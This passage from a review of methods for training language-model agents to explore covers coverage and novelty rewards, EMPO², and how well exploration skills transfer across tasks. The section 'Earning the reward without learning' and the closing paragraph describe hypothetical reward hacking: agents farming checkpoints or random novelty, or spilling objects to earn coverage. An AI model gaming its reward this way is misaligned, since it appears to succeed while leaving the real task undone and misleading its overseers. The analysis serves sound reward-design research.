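Ye and colleagues then trained models on five task attempts for every exploratory attempt, rewarding each exploratory attempt for its coverage. Qwen3-4B's average task success was 73.9% after task training alone and 77.2% after mixed training. When the models could explore before receiving the task, the success rate of the model with mixed training rose to 79.5%, while that of the model trained only on tasks fell slightly to 73.5%.

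More than half of the improvement therefore appeared without a separate exploration phase. After mixed training, only 25% of the actions in failed attempts were repeats, and the model recovered from 20% of its errors. Training only on exploration gave a much lower success rate, 48.7%, because the model got too little practice at finishing tasks.

#### Earning the reward without learning

Coverage is hard to inflate by repetition, because each checkpoint counts only once. But the program counts a checkpoint when the right text or action appears in the record, whether or not the model uses it. A model could open every drawer, earn the full reward and then write useless notes. The method also needs a simulator that can list what there is to find, which is rare outside games.

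*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes EMPO², a method that needs no such list. It compares each state's description with earlier ones and gives a novelty reward of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of similar states. If *n* includes the current visit, a hundred visits to the same room earn 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2 points. Visiting six new rooms earns 6 points, so the model gets more reward for exploring new rooms than for staying in one.

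A different weakness of this reward is that the model can earn points from random changes that teach it nothing about its task. If a room contains a screen that shows a random news story at every step, each step counts as a new state and earns a full point, as long as the descriptions differ enough. OPINE-World's priorities have the same weakness.

A model can explore better while visiting fewer states. In Sokoban, Chen and colleagues found that their better-trained model visited 25 distinct states, of which 12 (48%) lay on a path to success. The model with ordinary training visited 40, of which only 5 (12.5%) did. A reward for the number of new states would therefore have favoured the worse model.

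It is also difficult to measure usefulness afterwards. Guan and colleagues multiply the amount of extra information a model gathered, *E*, by its final reward *R* and call the result effective exploration. They call the rest wasted, so the net score is

$$RE-(1-R)E=(2R-1)E$$

When the final reward is above one half, any extra browsing raises this score, even if the model buys a product it saw on the first page. The paper acknowledges this problem.

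EMPO² has a partial safeguard because it also rewards completing the task. It also has the model write a short tip after each attempt, such as which room it searched without finding a wire, and read relevant tips in some later attempts. Some training updates then remove the tips from the prompt but still reinforce the successful actions, so that the model learns to act well without the tips.

On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school experiments with scores from −100 to 100, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 33.2 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 75.9 after training with EMPO², without using tips in the test. On the group of tasks that includes finding and lighting the red bulb, the score rose from 15.1 to 94.3. The study reports that the novelty reward kept the model's choices varied, but this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that reward.

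### Does the skill carry over?

Most of these results come from new examples of tasks the model had already practised. A model that has learned where mugs usually are may look like a good explorer in another kitchen of the same kind. The tests below differ from the practised tasks in more than the specific example. The figures are win rates for the plain bandit problem and success rates for the others.

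| Study | Training | Test | Comparison model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Easy bandits, 5 arms | Hard bandits, 20 arms | 34.0 | 48.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Chores such as heating and cleaning | Cooling an object | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | The same chores | Placing two objects | 36.0% | 50.2% |
| Tajwar and colleagues | Nine other kinds of task | Finding the best arm | 42.3% | 62.3% |
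| Chen and colleagues | Sokoban with one box | Larger Sokoban with two boxes | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Sokoban | FrozenLake | 17.2% | 15.9% |

The comparison model for the bandit problems and FrozenLake is untrained. The one for the chores was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training tasks, and the one for the larger Sokoban was trained directly on that version.

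Transfer was good when the new task resembled the old ones. Cooling and heating an object both involve taking it to an appliance, so a model that has learned one routine already knows most of the other. LaMer also stayed ahead of ordinary training when Jiang and colleagues added boxes to Sokoban or mines to Minesweeper. It led by about 10 points on the hardest version of Sokoban and about 5 on the hardest version of Minesweeper.

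Learning one game's rules did not help with another game. This is unsurprising because SPA trains the model to predict a particular game. Learning how boxes move does not teach a model how slippery ice works, and SPA did not train it to work out unknown rules.

The bandit result by Tajwar and colleagues is the best evidence here for a general skill, because none of the nine other kinds of task involves pulling arms. Twenty questions and Mastermind do teach a player to use a limited number of trials carefully. But the test also counted wrongly formatted answers as failures, so some of the 20-point gain may come from better formatting. Transfer was also uneven, and performance on Mastermind improved only minimally when that task was left out of training.

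Two other tests changed the conditions in more realistic ways. Ye and colleagues moved objects in ALFWorld, closed containers that were normally open and added similar-looking objects as distractors. Their mixed training gave the highest success rate and the smallest drop, provided the model could explore first. In the EMPO² tests, models switched between science topics, for example from biology to electricity, and could collect tips while their weights stayed fixed. Scores rose by an average of 136% within ten steps across three such switches, though the paper describes these findings as preliminary.

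### Small models and large ones

Apart from the Gemini models, every model these researchers trained had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Small models take little compute to train many times, but they have more obvious faults to correct. A small model that repeats an impossible action until its time runs out can improve a great deal by learning to try something else, which a stronger model may already do.

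Claude Opus 4.5, for example, covered 89.5% of the checkpoints without any of Ye and colleagues' training, so it would have little room to improve with a reward for coverage in those environments. In Sokoban, GPT-OSS-20B solved 84.4% of puzzles within eight tries without SPA training. This was more than any of the small models solved after SPA training, although the best of them solved more on the first try.

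A method that helps a smaller model can harm a larger one. When Nie and colleagues added five examples of UCB's play, along with its calculations, to the prompt for the film task, Gemini 1.5 Flash's win rate rose from 46.4 to 60.7, but the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 64.3 to 25.0. The researchers suspect that the examples disrupted the larger model's usual reasoning. Although they changed only the prompt and not the weights, the result is a reason to retest each method on a larger model.

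Large models still explore poorly in ways that training might fix, such as leaving drawers unopened in RoboQuest. A reward for coverage would be easy to calculate there, since the simulator tracks where everything is. But the reward would also need a penalty for spilled balls and misplaced cubes, or the model could earn it by emptying every mug onto the floor.
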